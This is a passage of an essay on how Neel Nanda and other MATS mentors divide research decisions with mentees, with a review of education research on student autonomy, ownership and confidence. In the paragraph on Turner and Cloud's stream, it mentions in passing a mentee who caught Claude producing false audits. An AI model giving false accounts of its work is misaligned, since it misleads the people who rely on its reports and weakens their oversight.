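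Raymond D saw mismatches in both directions. Some mentees were unsure how to proceed at first because they expected direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own and hadn't always said so. Others were given a ready-made project but wanted more freedom. Nanda tells applicants that he expects independence, which should prevent some of these mismatches, though people can't always predict how they will cope.

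Raymond D's rough impression was that junior mentors more often wanted collaborators, while senior mentors with developed agendas wanted either people to run experiments or people who could find their own work. Erik Jenner, now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, was one of the most junior MATS mentors when he commented on the post. He wanted mentees to join his existing projects or start new ones close to his interests. He wrote that he was "probably not the best mentor" for anyone planning to develop their own ideas from scratch.

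In return, Jenner offered help that senior mentors might be too busy to give, such as reviewing code, which Nanda often doesn't read. Jenner also hoped his mentees would go on to develop their own ideas about alignment, but he wanted to stay closer to their work in the meantime.

### Who decides what in other streams

The summer 2026 MATS listings show several ways to divide the decisions. Nanda's row gives his 2025 arrangement, and a dash means the listing doesn't include that information.

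| Stream | Who chooses the problem | Who decides during the project | Regular contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Mentees, with his suggestions | Mentees, with his advice | 1.5 hours a week per pair |
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors set the direction | Mentees have "significant tactical freedom" | 1 hour a week |
| Megastream, a large group of mentors | Researchers pitch projects and mentees state preferences; mentees can pitch too | The project's primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones | Weekly meeting |
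| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and mentee together, within the centre's goals | – | At least 1 hour a week, sometimes 2 to 3 |
| Abram Demski, agent foundations | Mentor and mentee together, by about week two | – | 1 hour alone and 2 in a group each week |

The cybersecurity mentors follow Nanda's argument about feedback more strictly than he does. They make the slow, difficult choice of direction themselves and leave the quick decisions to the mentees. That probably prevents some bad projects, but the mentees get less practice at choosing a project.

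Megastream mentees get some of that practice. They hear dozens of pitches from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, then have about a week to try projects before saying which they prefer. They can compare plausible problems without having to invent one.

Mentors can give mentees more freedom without spending less time with them. Compared with the cybersecurity mentors, Nanda leaves more of the decisions to his mentees but also schedules more time with each pair.

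Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic give the choice of problem much more time. One of their mentees from early 2026, who also caught Claude's false audits, said the team spent about five of the 12 weeks looking for an idea. They ran small experiments to see what was worth pursuing, and the mentors encouraged them to follow their own ideas. The mentee had the impression that most other teams spent up to two weeks looking at one or two projects before starting work.

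Every Thursday, the mentee and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week with the mentors. The mentee wrote that experiments went to these meetings "to die and then be reborn". The mentors also pressed them to move faster and be more ambitious. The pair had a lot of freedom to choose a direction, but had to defend their choice every week.

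A five-week search leaves seven weeks for the project, while a team that chooses in one week has 11, so the longer search has to find an idea that yields nearly 60% more per week to make up for the delay. It looks more worthwhile for mentees who stay on for the 6 to 12 month extension, or who learn something about choosing problems from the search. A long search could also go badly without close contact. Mentors from early MATS cohorts noticed that many mentees became discouraged if they couldn't find a promising direction quickly.

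Some university supervisors hand over control much as Nanda does. Alexander Hägele supervises student projects at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. His rule in *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me* is "I make suggestions, you make decisions". He explains that the student knows the details much better than he does and that some of his suggestions will be completely off. He usually meets each student for 30 to 45 minutes a week and is happy for them to cancel if there is nothing to discuss.

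Hägele expects students to handle bugs and computer setup themselves, since this is part of learning. But he considers it his job to help if they are stuck on something big, or stuck for a full day. He also tells them to send questions as they come up instead of saving them for the meeting.

However, Hägele's students have less to lose than Nanda's. He tells them that he doesn't expect them to publish and that a project for course credit is fine. Nanda's mentees usually aim for a conference paper, and many want a job in the field afterwards. So Hägele can more easily let a student make a poor decision and learn from it.

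### PhDs and industry teams

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that PhD students often have a lot of autonomy but not much support, and that some thrive on this while others do badly. Researchers in industry often have less autonomy, but they can join larger projects with more resources, and they learn more engineering. He thinks differences between teams usually matter more than whether a team is in a university or a company.

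Nanda judges PhDs by what he has seen of other people's. Some people he respects recommend a PhD because nobody can really stop students from doing what they want. He agrees that the field needs people who can set new research agendas, and that being left alone for a while to work out what to do can be one of the best ways to learn how. Managers in industry are less likely to allow this.

Nanda also warns that good researchers may be bad supervisors, and that the most famous ones are often the worst because they have no time. By this reasoning, applicants should be a little wary of Nanda himself, though his fixed weekly check-in protects his mentees from the worst of this, since they know when they will next talk to him. He advises asking a supervisor's students in private how much time they get and what they would change. Raymond D also recommends asking a mentor's previous mentees.

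In these terms, Nanda offers much of the freedom of a PhD with more reliable support, but for three months instead of several years. His mentees therefore can't recover from a term wasted on a bad idea the way a PhD student can, because the programme would be over.

### What Nanda's mentees have done

In his August 2025 notice, Nanda wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and had 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former mentees did interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS lists one former mentee, Joseph Bloom, as the institute's head of model transparency. MATS's summer page has a newer count of his mentees but no new figures for their papers or jobs.

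Seven out of 50 is 14%. MATS reports that 75% of all its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That 75% covers a far wider range of jobs, so the two figures can't show whether Nanda's mentees do better or worse.

Some of these jobs are also with Nanda. Arthur Conmy, one of the seven, works for him, and Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, another former mentee, to leave a PhD early and join his team. Nanda had good reason to hire people whose work he knew well, but their jobs partly reflect his own opinion of them. Both had written several strong interpretability papers before he mentored them, so they would probably have found good jobs without him, though they say he still added a fair amount.

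Nanda also reports that the median participant in the exploration phase rated it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. About three quarters of participants don't reach the research phase, so the high median can't come only from those who do. Still, participants had to guess how valuable the alternative use of those five weeks would have been.

A median also doesn't show how little some people got from the phase. If a third of the group had wasted their time, the median could still be two. Nanda admits that the format suits some people badly, so a future applicant would learn more from the number who rated it below one.

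### Mentoring or selection?

Nanda's published results don't show how much difference his supervision makes. His mentees had already passed his application task and sprint, and people who can do that would often do well under any competent mentor. Suppose nine in ten of them publish a good paper. His supervision makes a large difference if only seven in ten would have done so with another mentor, but almost none if nearly nine in ten would have.

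Comparing the people just above and below the cut would help. Someone who came ninth in the sprint is probably much like someone who came eighth, so a large gap between them a few years later would be hard to attribute to talent. But some people below the cut also got Nanda's help with a paper or found another MATS mentor, which makes the comparison much less informative. Each cohort also has only a few people near the cut, so chance could easily produce a gap or hide one.

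Even a clear gap wouldn't show that ownership was the cause. Nanda's mentees also get his ideas, his reference, money for computing, and other researchers to talk to. Turner and Cloud's mentee avoided two dead ends because other mentees mentioned over dinner that somebody was already pursuing those ideas. Research managers also help. The median mentor in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reported accomplishing 10% more because of them.

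To isolate the effect of ownership, a mentor would have to randomly assign similar mentees either to choose their own problem or to be given one. Nobody has reported doing this in Nanda's stream, so the best evidence on ownership comes from universities.

### Autonomy with guidance

*Promoting doctoral students' research self-efficacy* (Overall, Deane and Peterson, 2011) examined how supervision relates to students' confidence that they can do research. Students whose supervisors encouraged them to think and act for themselves were more confident, although they weren't more satisfied with their supervision once other kinds of support were taken into account. Confidence was highest among students who had a lot of both autonomy and academic guidance.

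Students with a lot of personal support but little autonomy reported lower confidence. A kind mentor who makes every decision may therefore leave a mentee feeling less capable. These results also don't offer much support for giving a mentee freedom and then disappearing, because the best combination included guidance.

Nanda's approach resembles that combination, though it is unclear whether 90 minutes a week counts as a lot of guidance. The cause could also run the other way, since supervisors may give more freedom to students who already seem confident. And confidence is a doubtful goal by Nanda's own standards, because he thinks it often comes well before good judgement.

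PhD students who feel competent also seem less likely to quit. Litalien (2015), in *Dropout intentions in PhD studies*, compared people who had completed a PhD with people who hadn't (422 in total), then followed 1,060 enrolled students over two trimesters to see who intended to quit. Students' sense of their own competence was the most important factor in both studies. Advisor support affected the intention to quit only indirectly, through students' motivation. On this evidence, showing mentees that they can do the work may help as much as giving them more freedom.

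Some of the benefit may also depend on who the students are. *Internal Motivation among Doctoral Students* found that students with more support from people at the university had stronger internal motivation, but the students' own disposition to act autonomously accounted for the whole association. Good support may strengthen that disposition, or students who already have it may notice and use support better. In the second case, Nanda's habit of selecting independent people explains part of the benefit. For students without that disposition, a great deal of freedom can feel like chaos and add to self-doubt.

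### Ownership in undergraduate research

David Hanauer and colleagues tried to measure undergraduates' ownership directly by analysing the language students used in interviews. According to *Enhancing research for undergraduates through a nanotechnology training program*, they found that research experiences fostered more ownership than teaching laboratories, and that ownership helped students persist in science.

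Much of the later work is about courses in which a whole class does real research. *Development and Implementation of a Bioinnovation Focused Course-Based Research Experience* lists five things that should increase ownership, and only one is letting students decide on questions and methods. The others are personal interest, results that matter to other scientists, contact with peers and experts, and problems that take serious thought. In that course, students could choose how to modify a gel or change the conditions for growing cells, but the instructors had already chosen the field. This is closer to the cybersecurity stream's tactical freedom than to what Nanda asks for.

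The gains in such courses can be fairly large. *Student Outcomes From a Large-Enrollment Introductory Course-Based Undergraduate Research Experience* compares students' confidence in their research skills before and after a course on soil microbes. Their confidence rose significantly for nine of ten skills, by between 0.16 and 0.85 standard deviations, and rose most for writing a research proposal. But a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain came from ownership and how much from being taught the skills.

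Comparisons with other students also have problems. In *From genetics to biotechnology*, 46 students on a synthetic biology course took a survey about ownership, confidence and whether they saw themselves as scientists. They scored about as high as research-course students in a 2017 study by Hanauer's group, and higher than students in traditional labs. However, the comparison scores came from a separate study, and 41 of the 46 students were in their third or fourth year, so most had already stuck with their studies for some time.

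Selection is a problem in this research too. *Combining Microbial Culturing With Mathematical Modeling* describes a course at the University of California, Davis, in which students "own every step" of a project. The course was an elective and, according to the paper, probably attracted unusually motivated students, though Nanda's selection process is far stricter.

This literature generally recommends teaching skills before responsibility. *Models of Classroom Assessment for Course-Based Research Experiences* proposes that instructors first make sure students can carry out a range of scientific procedures, using informal discussions to check and improve their work, and then develop the students' sense of personal responsibility. The paper doesn't test this model, but it fits Nanda's advice to learn the quick skills before research taste. His selection process, though, lets him hand over responsibility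 early.

Handing over a project also has a downside for the mentor. *Students as ecologists*, a guide to mentoring undergraduates, warns that mentors who need publications to advance may lose motivation when they have to spend extra time helping a student lead a paper. It recommends making students co-authors until the mentor's position is more secure. Nanda already leads a team and has many papers, so he can accept the risk that a project fails or takes longer. Close collaboration may be safer for a junior mentor.

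### Applying this to 12 weeks

Students seem to feel more ownership of longer projects. *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* compares students who did research for a full course, for a shorter module or not at all. Those on the full course reported significantly more say in the research than either of the other groups, and were more likely to describe the project as entirely their own design. A former student interviewed in *Emotions and feelings in neuroscience education across career stages* felt some ownership of their master's project but more of their PhD, because the master's project was short and left little room for planning.

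Another person interviewed there said that working independently on something the supervisors cared about created a sense of responsibility. The supervisors planned to use the data themselves, which made the student take the work more seriously. Nanda's mentees may well feel something similar even in a short programme, given how invested they find him.

A mentee works 480 hours over the twelve weeks, while an undergraduate who spends six hours a week on a 15-week course works 90. Mentees therefore have much more time to make decisions and see some of the results, though far less than a PhD student has.

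Nanda's mentees also differ from the people in these studies. The more experienced ones may gain little from a supervisor who encourages them to voice their own ideas, and may need more guidance on what is already known in interpretability and which results to distrust. An undergraduate with good grades who has never chosen a research question might need that encouragement more.

These studies mostly measure confidence, motivation, ownership and persistence. Nanda wants his mentees to get better at choosing problems and running projects, and a survey of their confidence can't establish whether they have. A better test would be to have experienced researchers rate the problems that former mentees chose for their next projects, without knowing who chose each problem or who had mentored that person.
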